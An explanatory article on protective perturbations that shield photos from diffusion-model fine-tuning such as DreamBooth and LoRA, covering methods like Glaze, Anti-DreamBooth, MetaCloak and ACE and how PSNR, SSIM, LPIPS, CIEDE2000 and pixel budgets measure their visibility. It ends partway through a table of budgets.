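# Perturbations that protect photos from diffusion model fine-tuning: how they are evaluated and how visible they are

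## How can a change to a photo stop a model from learning it?

A protective perturbation is a small, computed change to the pixels of a photo or an artwork. The owner adds it before posting the picture so that an image generator later trained on the picture fails to reproduce the person or the artist's style. The idea took hold in early 2023, some months after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Glaze* how a Reddit user trained Stable Diffusion on the illustrator Hollie Mengert's work and gave the resulting model away. They timed such a training run at about 18 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

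This kind of training is called personalization. Someone takes a trained image generator and trains it further ("fine-tunes" it) on a few pictures until it can depict a particular person, object or style. Whether a barely visible change to those pictures can disrupt the fine-tuning depends on how the generator processes them.

### How the generator learns an image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computing power. A neural network called the encoder first compresses the photo into a latent, a much smaller grid of numbers from which a decoder can rebuild the photo with little loss. In Stable Diffusion, the latent of a 512 by 512 pixel photo holds 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 colour values in the photo itself.

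All further training happens on latents. For each training step the program draws some random noise $\epsilon$ and a random timestep $t$, which sets how much of the noise to mix into the latent $z$. At a low timestep the noisy latent $z_t$ still shows most of the picture; at the highest, almost nothing but noise remains. A second network, the denoiser, receives $z_t$, the timestep and a text description $c$, and has to predict the noise. Its average squared error is the denoising loss:

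$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the denoiser's weights and $\epsilon_\theta$ is its noise prediction. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, gradually removes the predicted noise, guided by a prompt, and decodes the result. A denoiser can separate noise from a particular face only if its weights contain information about that face, so a low loss on someone's photos goes together with the ability to generate pictures of that person.

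*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that three to five photos are enough to teach a diffusion model a new subject. The method pairs each photo with a caption containing a rare word and a class noun, such as "a photo of sks person", and continues ordinary training on those pairs. The rare word has to be nearly meaningless, because the model would first have to unlearn the associations of an English word like "special". The tokenizer tends to split a random string of characters into single letters, which have associations too, so Ruiz and colleagues instead searched the model's vocabulary for rare entries.

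Training on so few pictures makes the model give every "person" the subject's features and lose variety, repeating the poses in the photos. DreamBooth counters both effects by adding a second denoising error, called the prior-preservation term, to the training loss. This error is computed on about a thousand pictures of the plain class ("a photo of person"), which the original model generates before fine-tuning starts. With this term, about 1,000 training steps gave good results and took five minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

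LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, does the same job while training far fewer numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed it for language models. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W_0+BA$. If $W_0$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and the inner dimension (the rank) is 4, $B$ and $A$ together hold 8,000 numbers instead of a million. $B$ starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the original model. In practice, people use DreamBooth's recipe to train LoRA's matrices. Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023), in *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, report that this combination made up more than 90% of use on the open customization platform they surveyed.

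*Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) tabulates which parts of the generator different fine-tuning methods change. DreamBooth retrains the whole denoiser. LoRA adjusts only the denoiser's attention layers, which link the picture to the text. Either can also train the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers. None of the usual methods retrains the image encoder, and some protections exploit that.

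### The defender's problem

The defender, usually the person in the photos or the artist, adds a perturbation to each image, publishes the protected images and keeps the originals private. A stranger later collects the protected images and fine-tunes a generator on them. In *Anti-DreamBooth*, Le, Phung and colleagues (2023) formally define the task as choosing perturbations $\delta^{(i)}$ that make the stranger's fine-tuned model as bad as possible at depicting the person, while keeping each perturbation within a budget $\eta$, usually the largest change allowed to any pixel value. They count the defence as successful if the generated images are badly distorted, show no recognizable human, or show somebody else.

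This is an optimization inside an optimization, because each candidate change to the photos alters the stranger's training run and has to be judged by the model that run produces. An exact solution would have to trace the influence of each pixel through about a thousand training steps. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023) note in *MetaCloak* that this computation would not fit on most current machines. All the methods below therefore use approximations.

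The defender also doesn't know which base model, rare word, prompt or fine-tuning method the stranger will use, so they compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that the effect carries over. Le and colleagues argue that these choices are often easy to guess, since few good open generators existed at the time and people tend to keep the default word and prompt.

A surrogate requires access to some model's weights, which closed commercial services do not give. For closed image editors, *MIRAGE* (2026) uses perturbations that trigger the moderation filter that runs before generation, so the service refuses the request. It reports success rates above 88%. A stranger who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion at home does not have to run such a filter. *BlurGuard* (2025) also points out that no perturbation helps once an unprotected copy of the photo is public, because the stranger can use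 that copy instead.

### Computing the perturbation

The protection comes from the direction of the change, so random noise within the same budget does very little. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, tested random noise against AI editing of single photos. The edits stayed much closer to those of an untouched photo than they did with computed perturbations of equal strength.

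Nearly all methods find that direction with projected gradient descent. This technique comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a classifier err. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that it is the strongest attack that uses only gradients. Applied to the denoising loss, it works as follows.

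1. Take the current version of the photo (at first the clean image), encode it, add noise and compute the surrogate's loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction and strength of the loss's response to a slight increase. In this step the weights stay fixed and the photo changes, the reverse of ordinary training.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by the same small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
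4. Clip the result. A value that has moved further than $\eta$ from the clean image goes back to the limit, and a value outside the range of valid colours goes back into it.
5. Repeat with fresh noise.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the clipping:

$$x'_k=\Pi_{x,\eta}\left(x'_{k-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'}L)\right)$$

Le and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005 and $\eta$ to 0.05 and ran 50 or 100 rounds, depending on the variant. A pixel value that moves the same way each time reaches its limit after ten rounds. Step 3 discards the size of the gradient, so a patch of plain sky can change as much as a patch of hair, even though the change is easier to notice in the sky. Mądry and colleagues used the per-pixel limit as a stand-in for visual similarity and left the search for better ones to later research.

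### What the methods attack

The most direct choice is to raise the denoising loss. In *Adversarial Example Does Good*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) do this with the procedure above, drawing new noise and a new timestep each round so that the perturbation does not depend on one draw. Their method, AdvDM, makes the photo improbable under the model. They designed it to counter textual inversion, a form of personalization that learns a numerical code for one new word and leaves the generator unchanged.

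DreamBooth is harder to disrupt because it changes the model's weights. Training lowers the denoising loss, so a photo that the original model denoises poorly may become easy to denoise after a few hundred steps of training on it. Anti-DreamBooth, the method of Le and colleagues, therefore simulates the fine-tuning while it computes the perturbation. In each cycle, the program copies the surrogate model, fine-tunes the copy on some clean photos of the person, and uses the copy to update the perturbations. It then trains the surrogate on the newly protected images. In tests, this alternation mostly worked better than using a surrogate trained once on clean photos, though the simpler version did slightly better on one of the two face datasets.

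Liu and colleagues object to using clean photos in that cycle, since the real stranger will have only protected ones. Their method, MetaCloak, trains its surrogates on protected images throughout. Before each update of the perturbation, it runs the training a few steps ahead to measure the current perturbation's later effect on the model. It also rotates through a pool of surrogates at different stages of training and applies random operations such as filtering to the images, so that the result depends less on one training run or one exact set of pixels.

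Another group of methods targets the image encoder. PhotoGuard, from Salman and colleagues, changes the pixels so that the encoder produces nearly the same latent as it would for a plain grey image. This takes little computation, and personalization doesn't change the encoder. A second version targets the final output of the whole generator. It needs so much memory that Salman and colleagues computed the gradient through only a few of the denoising steps. They designed both versions to protect photos from editing, where the generator is fixed.

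*Mist* (2023) applies the encoder attack to personalization and shows example pictures for textual inversion and DreamBooth. According to the survey *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* by Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), Mist uses a weighted sum of the encoder loss and AdvDM's denoising loss, and works best when the target image has high contrast and sharp edges.

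PhotoGuard and Mist also pull the photo towards a chosen target, but the choice of target is central to Glaze and ACE. Shan and colleagues argue that attacking all of an artwork's features wastes the allowed change on objects and layout, when the artist only needs to hide the style. Glaze first makes a copy of the artwork in a different style, such as Van Gogh's, and then changes the original until its features resemble those of the copy. Instead of limiting the change to each pixel, it penalizes visible difference above a set level, as measured by LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's features.

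ACE, by Zheng and colleagues, pulls the denoiser's prediction towards a target, the same busy black-and-white pattern for every photo, and also simulates fine-tuning. Le and colleagues had tried targeted versions too, but these protected far less than the untargeted ones. Zheng and colleagues found that the outcome depends heavily on the choice of target.

Zheng and colleagues also offer a hypothesis for why the perturbation still has an effect after training. A model that trains on protected images learns to cancel the error that the perturbation introduces. When it later generates a picture, it still applies this correction even though there is no perturbation to cancel, which leaves a pattern across the image. The corrections reinforce one another if every photo carries the same error, but partly conflict if the errors differ. As evidence, they compared the original model's error on protected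 images with the fine-tuned model's error on clean ones. For ACE, the cosine similarity was −0.30, where −1 would mean exact reversal and 0 no relation. This fits the hypothesis but leaves much of the error unexplained. Liu and colleagues explain the effect more loosely, saying that the model learns a false correlation between the rare word and the perturbation instead of tying the word to the face.

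### Cost and benefit

Evaluating any of these methods requires two comparisons. Comparing the protected image with the clean one shows how much damage the owner has accepted, and comparing the generated images with the real subject shows how badly the stranger's model has failed. Le and colleagues, for example, protected four photos of each person, fine-tuned a DreamBooth model on them and generated 30 images per prompt. They then used software to check whether each generated image contained a face and how closely that face matched the person's clean photos.

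Measuring how visible a perturbation is takes only the original and perturbed image files, and anyone who applies the same formula to them gets the same number. Measuring how well it protects against fine-tuning takes a complete training run, and the result depends on the base model, the prompt, the number of steps and the random draws. It also requires a control model fine-tuned on the clean images, because even that model sometimes produces pictures without a detectable face.

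A low image similarity score can be good or bad for a photo's owner, depending on which images are compared. Salman and colleagues used two such scores, PSNR and SSIM, to compare edits of a protected photo with edits of the clean one, where a low score is good for the owner. A low score between the protected photo and the clean photo means that the owner has posted a damaged picture.

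## What do PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS say about a protected photo?

Papers on protective perturbations usually measure the damage to a photo with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. PSNR is based on the squared change averaged over all pixels, SSIM compares small neighbourhoods of pixels, and LPIPS compares the original and protected photos using a neural network's internal features. Ye, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, report all three for eight protection methods, along with a measure of colour difference. The measures do not always rank the methods in the same order, because each weights the same pixel changes differently.

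### PSNR

Let $x$ be the clean image and $x'$ the protected one, each with $N$ pixel values between 0 and 255. (A colour pixel contributes three values.) PSNR starts from the mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-x'_i)^2,\qquad \mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The logarithm converts the ratio to decibels. Halving every change adds about 6 dB to the PSNR, and identical images have an infinite PSNR. A limit on the largest change to any pixel value guarantees a minimum PSNR.

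PSNR doesn't depend on where the changes are, so moving them all from the sky to the trees would leave it the same. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, objects that pixel-based distances in general treat all pixels alike, although people rely more on edges and on the regions that draw attention. Borji adds that noise is easier to notice on a line drawing than on a photo, because a drawing has no background texture to hide it.

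The formula also doesn't account for how changes to neighbouring pixels relate to each other. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, show this with five altered versions of a photo of a boat. They made one each by stretching the contrast, brightening, JPEG compression, blurring, and adding black and white specks, and adjusted each to a mean squared error of 210. All five therefore have a PSNR of 24.9 dB, but the blurred and compressed versions look far worse than the brightened one.

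### SSIM

Wang and colleagues proposed SSIM to address this problem. They assumed that human vision is adapted to extracting the structure of a scene, which stays the same when the lighting changes, so they wanted a score that treats changes in brightness and contrast separately from changes in structure.

An 11 by 11 pixel window slides across both images, with more weight on the pixels near its centre. At each position the program computes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the pixel values in each image, and the covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$ between the two. It then multiplies two fractions:

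$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xx'}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2}$$

The left fraction compares brightness, and the right one compares contrast and pattern together, which Wang and colleagues define separately and then merge. The constants keep the fractions stable when the denominators would otherwise be close to zero. For 8-bit images, $C_1=(0.01\cdot255)^2\approx6.5$ and $C_2=(0.03\cdot255)^2\approx58.5$. The photo's score is the average over all window positions. Identical images score 1, and a window can score below zero if its pattern is inverted.

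A little algebra shows how SSIM relates to PSNR. Subtracting each fraction from 1 gives

$$\frac{(\mu_x-\mu_{x'})^2}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2-2\sigma_{xx'}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2}$$

The two numerators add up to the mean squared error inside the window. SSIM therefore splits the error that PSNR uses into a brightness part and a pattern part. It divides the brightness part by roughly the window's squared brightness, and the pattern part by roughly the window's contrast. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) uses the same identity to question SSIM's reputation as a model of perception.

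### Three patches with the same error

In grey patches with an average value of 128, brightening every pixel by 8 levels gives a mean squared error of 64 and a PSNR of 30.1 dB. Independent noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 8 gives the same error on average, and so the same PSNR. SSIM divides this error by a very different amount in each case.

| Change | Patch | PSNR | SSIM divides 64 by | SSIM |
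|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter by 8 levels | Any contrast | 30.1 dB | 34,887 | 0.998 |
| Noise, standard deviation 8 | Nearly flat (standard deviation 2) | 30.1 dB | 131 | 0.51 |
| Noise, standard deviation 8 | Textured (standard deviation 40) | 30.1 dB | 3,323 | 0.98 |

A photo with a PSNR of 30.1 dB can thus have an SSIM of about 0.5 or almost 1. SSIM is at least lower for a clear sky, where grain is easier to see than in foliage.

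The example also shows that SSIM depends on the photo as well as the perturbation. A paper that tests a method on close-up portraits against plain walls will tend to report a lower SSIM than one that tests it on busy street scenes. The penalty on smooth areas also depends on $C_2$. If the noise on the nearly flat patch has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 8, $C_2$ makes up most of the denominator and SSIM is 0.94. Wang and colleagues call their settings for the constants "somewhat arbitrary", though they found that moderate variations made little difference in their tests.

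For those tests, Wang and colleagues compressed 29 photos into 344 JPEG and JPEG2000 versions. Between 13 and 25 people, mostly male college students, rated the quality of each version from "Bad" to "Excellent". SSIM predicted the average ratings better than PSNR did. This result may not hold for protected photos, because compression mostly removes fine detail, whereas a protective perturbation adds it. The raters also judged quality rather than whether they could see a change. In Wang and colleagues' example of the contrast-stretched boat, the difference from the original is easy to see, but the picture still looks good and has an SSIM of 0.92.

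### Where SSIM misleads

SSIM's brightness fraction divides by the squared brightness, so a tiny change near black has a large effect on the score. For a black patch and one that is 2 levels brighter, the formula gives 0.62, although *Understanding SSIM* notes that the two are hard to tell apart. At a difference of 26 levels, the score is already about 0.01, so larger differences can barely lower it further. A perturbation in black hair or a night sky can therefore lower SSIM more than its visibility justifies.

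With colour, SSIM usually errs the other way and understates visible differences. The common procedure converts both images to greyscale first, and blue contributes only about 11% to the grey value. Raising the blue in a patch by 16 levels changes its grey value by less than 2. *Understanding SSIM* shows pairs of plain colours that differ visibly and still score about 0.99. The perturbation in a protected photo changes the red, green and blue values separately, so part of the change can cancel out in the conversion. Another procedure computes SSIM for brightness and for two colour channels and combines the scores with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the same photo gets a different score.

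Fine regular patterns can also produce very low scores. *Understanding SSIM* added and subtracted 6 levels in a pixel-sized checkerboard and compared the result with a version with the checkerboard reversed. The difference has little or no visible effect at normal size, but SSIM fell below zero in many places. Scores are instead too high near strong edges, because the edge's contrast raises the denominator across the whole window, including the smooth area beside the edge, where noise remains visible.

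The SSIM score for the same two image files depends on the software that computes it. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares widely used implementations, which differ in the window they use and in whether they shrink the image first. The video tool FFMPEG uses a square window of 8 by 8 pixels. The Python library scikit-image offers square and bell-shaped windows and leaves the image at full size. Libvmaf, a video quality library, shrinks large images before computing the score. The recommended version of SSIM also shrinks any larger image until its shorter side measures 256 pixels. Wang and colleagues halved the size of their pictures before computing the scores that they compared with human ratings.

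Shrinking a photo before computing SSIM can raise the score considerably when the perturbation is fine. Photos in this field typically measure 512 by 512 pixels, so the recommended version would halve their width and height. If it averages each block of four pixels, the standard deviation of independent noise falls from 8 to 4. SSIM on the nearly flat patch above then rises from 0.51 to 0.81, assuming the patch's own faint variation is smooth enough to survive the averaging. Two papers can therefore report those two values for the same protected photo if only one of them shrinks it first.

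### LPIPS

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures the distance between two images in the internal features of a neural network. Features that networks learn for recognizing objects are also useful for many other tasks. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) tested whether distance in these features matches how different two images look to people.

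The program runs both images through the network. Each layer $l$ produces a grid of $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions, with a list of feature values at each position, one per channel. The program scales each list to length 1, which gives $\hat y^l_{hw}$ for the clean image and $\hat y'^l_{hw}$ for the protected one. It subtracts one from the other, multiplies each channel by a weight from the list $w_l$, and adds up the squares. Finally, it averages over positions and sums over layers:

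$$d(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y'^l_{hw})\right\rVert_2^2$$

Identical images have a distance of 0.

The weights come from human choices. Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 of them in a dataset called BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity). Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and picked the version closer to the original, taking about three seconds per choice. Some distortions were traditional, such as noise, blur, colour shifts, warping and JPEG compression, alone or in pairs. Others came from 96 small neural networks trained to produce typical artefacts. A further test set used the output of real programs that enlarge, deblur or colour pictures or create in-between video frames. Two people judged each training example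 and five judged each test example. About 90% of the workers got at least 14 of 15 obvious control questions right.

The patches are small so that people compare low-level appearance rather than scene content. A 512 by 512 pixel photo would hold 64 of them, and the study's participants never judged a whole portrait.

LPIPS can use AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet, three image classifiers of different sizes. In the "lin" version, the network stays fixed and training adjusts only the channel weights, 1,152 of them for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG. The training improves the predictions of a small extra network, which uses the distances of the two distorted patches to predict which one people chose. Zhang and colleagues also retrained whole networks on the choices. This helped on the kinds of distortion in the training data but worked less well than the lin version on the output of real programs. Different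 networks give different values for the same pair of images, so an LPIPS value means little without the name of the network, which Ye and colleagues do not give.

Zhang and colleagues scored each measure by how often it matched the human choices. If four of five people preferred one patch, a measure that ranked that patch first scored 80%. Guessing would score 50%, and even a person would not reach 100%, because people disagree with one another.

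| Agreement with human choices | Traditional distortions | Output of real programs | All test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (same order as PSNR) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 60.3% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| AlexNet features, equal weights | 70.6% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet lin | 73.9% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| LPIPS, VGG lin | 76.0% | 64.1% | 69.2% |
| Another person | 80.8% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

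The results on real programs are the fairer test, because LPIPS was trained on the same types of distortion as in the first column. On the real programs, the AlexNet version of LPIPS closes a little over half of the gap between squared error and a human judge. Most of the gain comes from the network's features, and the fitted weights add little. SSIM does no better than squared error on these patches, partly because many of them are shifted or warped, which SSIM was not designed to handle.

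BAPPS is still used as a benchmark, for instance in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), but it lacks the kind of noise used to protect photos. Its noise is random or comes from image-processing networks, whereas protective perturbations are computed to disturb a network.

### When the change targets a network

LPIPS depends on a neural network, which small computed changes can mislead. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) used projected gradient descent, the technique that produces most protective perturbations, to push an image's features as far as possible from those of the original. They let each pixel value change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 levels of 255, the same limit that Le and colleagues set for Anti-DreamBooth. LPIPS then exceeded 0.5 for nearly all the test images. On the BAPPS choices, changes of at most 8/255 lowered LPIPS's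 agreement with people by up to 15 percentage points. Ghazanfari and colleagues call the 0.05 changes nearly imperceptible, but they did not ask viewers, and 13 levels can be visible on smooth skin, so some of the rise in LPIPS may reflect visible change.

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) picked 12,227 BAPPS examples in which all the judges had preferred the same patch. They altered that patch slightly until a similarity measure ranked it below the other one. This worked against every measure they tested, including traditional ones. Changes computed against the AlexNet version of LPIPS also reversed the rankings of other measures.

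A protective perturbation targets the image generator, so any effect on LPIPS is incidental and probably weaker than in these experiments. But perturbations computed for one network often affect others, so the LPIPS score of a protected photo may overstate how different it looks from the original.

The score can also understate how visible the perturbation is if the protection method uses that score. Glaze keeps LPIPS low while it computes the perturbation, so a low LPIPS afterwards mainly confirms that the program met its target. Wang and colleagues showed how far optimization can move a score. They started from a very noisy picture with an SSIM of 0.30 and adjusted the pixels to increase SSIM while keeping the mean squared error constant. SSIM rose to 0.93, while PSNR stayed at 14.2 dB.

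### Averages and faces

All three measures average over the whole photo, although a viewer may mostly look at the face. Suppose a photo shows someone in front of a hedge, smooth skin fills a tenth of the picture, and noise with a standard deviation of 8 covers all of it. With the patch values from above, SSIM is 0.51 on the skin and 0.98 on the hedge, so the average is still 0.93. If the noise covers only the skin, PSNR is 40.1 dB for the whole photo but still 30.1 dB for the skin alone.

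LPIPS dilutes local damage in the same way, because it averages over positions in each layer. Computing LPIPS on the same rectangle around the face, cropped from the clean and protected images, reduces this effect. Both crops should keep their original resolution, since enlarging them also enlarges the pattern that the network receives. Wang and colleagues had already suggested that SSIM could give more weight to selected regions, but they used equal weights in their own tests. LPIPS still averages within the face crop, so it can miss a conspicuous blotch on one cheek.

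### Texture and colour

DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity), like LPIPS, compares features from a trained network, but it does so with fractions like those in SSIM. One fraction uses the average of each channel over the whole image, which describes texture regardless of position. The other uses the covariance between the two images, which describes structure. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions* (2024) describes the texture term as DISTS's addition to LPIPS. If one patch of grass replaces another, the blades no longer line up, but the channel averages barely change, so DISTS stays lower than a position-by-position comparison would. For a protected photo, DISTS can help distinguish grain that blends into existing texture from grain that adds texture to smooth skin. Ghildyal and Liu describe it as robust to many ordinary distortions, but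 this does not imply that it resists a computed attack.

CIEDE2000 covers the colour changes that a greyscale SSIM misses. It is a standard formula for the difference between two colours, widely used to check displays and printed materials. The program converts both colours to a colour space designed around human vision, and computes their differences in lightness ($\Delta L'$), colourfulness ($\Delta C'$) and hue ($\Delta H'$):

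$$\Delta E_{00}=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2+R_T\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}$$

The divisors $S$ adjust for the eye's uneven sensitivity across colours, and $R_T$ is a correction that matters mainly for blues. The formula gives one number per pixel. To combine these across the photo, Ye and colleagues take the square root of the sum of the squared values, so their totals run into the thousands and grow with image size. Their photos are 512 by 512 pixels, so dividing a total by 512 gives the root mean square difference per pixel.

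The table shows four of their methods on face photos, with each pixel value changed by up to 16/255. FSGM, the simpler version of Anti-DreamBooth, trains its surrogate once. SimAC is a later method that selects which timesteps to attack.

| Method | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | CIEDE2000 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGM | 29.0 dB | 0.69 | 0.41 | 6.7 |
| SimAC | 28.1 dB | 0.65 | 0.39 | 7.4 |
| MetaCloak | 27.5 dB | 0.64 | 0.44 | 7.6 |
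| Mist | 27.4 dB | 0.60 | 0.43 | 8.0 |

By PSNR, SSIM and colour difference, FSGM damages the photos least and Mist most, but by LPIPS, SimAC damages them least and MetaCloak most. The differences in LPIPS are small, and Ye and colleagues do not report how much the values vary between photos. Even so, if a paper reported only one of these measures, the method it ranked best could depend on which measure it used.

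### Is there a threshold of visibility?

No PSNR value marks the point at which people begin to notice a change. As the patch example shows, noise on a flat wall and noise in dense texture can both score 30.1 dB. Wang and colleagues found the same problem with compressed photos. A photo of motorbikes looked better than one of caps, although its PSNR was about 1 dB lower.

*Understanding SSIM* mentions a rule of thumb that images with an SSIM of 0.99 or more are indistinguishable. Its own colour pairs are counterexamples, as is the brightened boat from the experiment by Wang and colleagues, which scores 0.99 after a shift of about 14 levels. Images with a much lower SSIM can also look the same, as the two nearly black patches do with a score of 0.62.

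*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual bands for CIEDE2000, a measure of colour difference. A difference below 1 is imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 is visible on close examination, and one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance. Converted to values per pixel, the results of Ye and colleagues run from 1.7 to 2.5 for changes of up to 4/255 and from 6.7 to 8.6 for changes of up to 16/255, which puts all the stronger perturbations in the band visible at a glance. These bands probably overstate the visibility of a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel, because the formula compares two single colours. In a photo with fine grain, the eye partly averages out the colour errors of neighbouring pixels, especially from a distance. The bands are a better guide for broad patches of tint.

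Ghazanfari and colleagues state that people can see the difference between two images once LPIPS exceeds 0.5, and attribute this threshold to earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues. By that standard, the changes made by all eight methods in the comparison by Ye and colleagues would be invisible even at 16/255, where their LPIPS ranges from 0.39 to 0.46. This result contradicts the CIEDE2000 bands. The threshold is also hard to reconcile with Ghazanfari and colleagues' claim that their own changes, nearly all of them above 0.5, are almost imperceptible.

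The conflict may come partly from units. The attacks that Ghazanfari and colleagues adopt from Laidlaw and colleagues limit the unsquared distance between features, whereas the LPIPS formula adds up squared distances. If the threshold applies to the unsquared distance, it corresponds to 0.25 on the squared scale, and all eight methods would exceed it at 16/255. The choice of network would also change the number. According to Ghildyal and Liu, Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS agrees well with human opinion of adversarial images. That supports using LPIPS to rank perturbations, but it does not establish the value at which a change becomes visible.

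BAPPS contains some direct evidence about visibility. In a test separate from the forced-choice task, Zhang and colleagues showed workers an original patch for one second, a blank gap for a quarter of a second, and a distorted patch for one second, then asked whether the patches were the same. Workers answered "same" for 27.9% of the distorted pairs. Zhang and colleagues used these answers to check whether a measure gives the smallest distances to the pairs that people confuse most often. Across measures, performance on this test had a correlation of 0.93 with performance on the forced-choice task. Zhang and colleagues did not derive a cut-off value from the answers, and *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions* points out that LPIPS has no underlying model of how people make such choices. Without one, an LPIPS of 0.1 cannot be converted into a probability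 that someone will notice the change.

A just noticeable difference, the smallest change that a viewer can reliably detect, also depends on the viewing conditions. *Understanding SSIM* notes that a pixel-sized black-and-white checkerboard can look the same as plain grey, depending on the monitor and the distance. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS use only the two image files, so a photo gets the same score whether it is viewed on a phone at arm's length or enlarged on a desktop monitor. A threshold for protected photos would have to come from people viewing such photos under stated conditions.

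## What does a perturbation budget limit, and can budgets be compared?

A perturbation budget limits how far a perturbation may change an image. Papers often compare protection methods at the same budget to show that one protects better than another without damaging the image more. This comparison is fair only if the stated numbers mean the same thing for each method and equal budgets lead to equally visible changes, and published results cast doubt on both conditions.

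### Kinds of budget

For a clean image $x$ and a protected image $x'$, the usual cap on pixel changes requires

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty=\max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le\eta$$

The expression on the left, the L-infinity norm, is the largest change to any colour value in the image. Under a budget of 8 levels, every colour value in the photo may rise or fall by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The budget doesn't restrict how many values change, or whether neighbouring values change together, so one altered pixel in a corner and grain across a whole face can reach the same limit.

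A budget can also limit the number of pixels that change (the L0 norm). On its own, this limit would let a few pixels turn from black to white, so *Location Matters* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also caps the size of each change. Its method, SEAL, changes 5% of a photo's pixels (13,107 of 262,144) and no colour value by more than 0.05.

Glaze's penalty on LPIPS, which takes the place of a cap on pixel values, has the form

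$$\lambda\cdot\max\left(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')-p,\;0\right)$$

Here $p$ is the chosen LPIPS level and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The result can still exceed $p$ if the gain in protection outweighs the penalty, whereas clipping strictly enforces a cap on pixel changes. No formula converts $p$ into such a cap, because the LPIPS of a given change depends on the photo and the pattern. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) combines the two kinds of limit, using a cap of 2/255 and an LPIPS constraint.

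### Budgets in use and the lowest PSNR they allow

Researchers mostly set the budget by weighing protection against image quality in their own tests. Zheng and colleagues chose 4/255 for their method ACE because they found that 8/255 and 16/255 add perceptible noise. They also cite a survey of artists in support, but the survey they describe in detail compared generated images, not protected ones. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, also use 4/255 when they show the output of different methods side by side. *RotGuard* (2026) tested 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 and chose 8/255 as a compromise.

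Other papers give every method in a comparison the same perturbation budget. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) uses 12/255. *CAT* (2025), which tests a way to overcome protections, uses 16/255 for all the methods it covers, even Glaze.

A cap on pixel values also sets a worst case for PSNR. The error is largest if every value moves by the full budget of $b$ levels, which makes the mean squared error $b^2$. The PSNR formula then gives

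$$\mathrm{PSNR}_{\min}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{b^2}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{b}$$

The budget sets a minimum score for any photo protected within it, and doubling the budget lowers that minimum by 6 dB. In the table, each budget is treated as a fraction of the full range from black to white.

| Stated budget | Where it is in use | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | *Beyond User-Side Defenses* | 42.1 dB |
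| 4/255 | ACE; comparison by Xu and colleagues | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | *RotGuard* | 30.1 dB |
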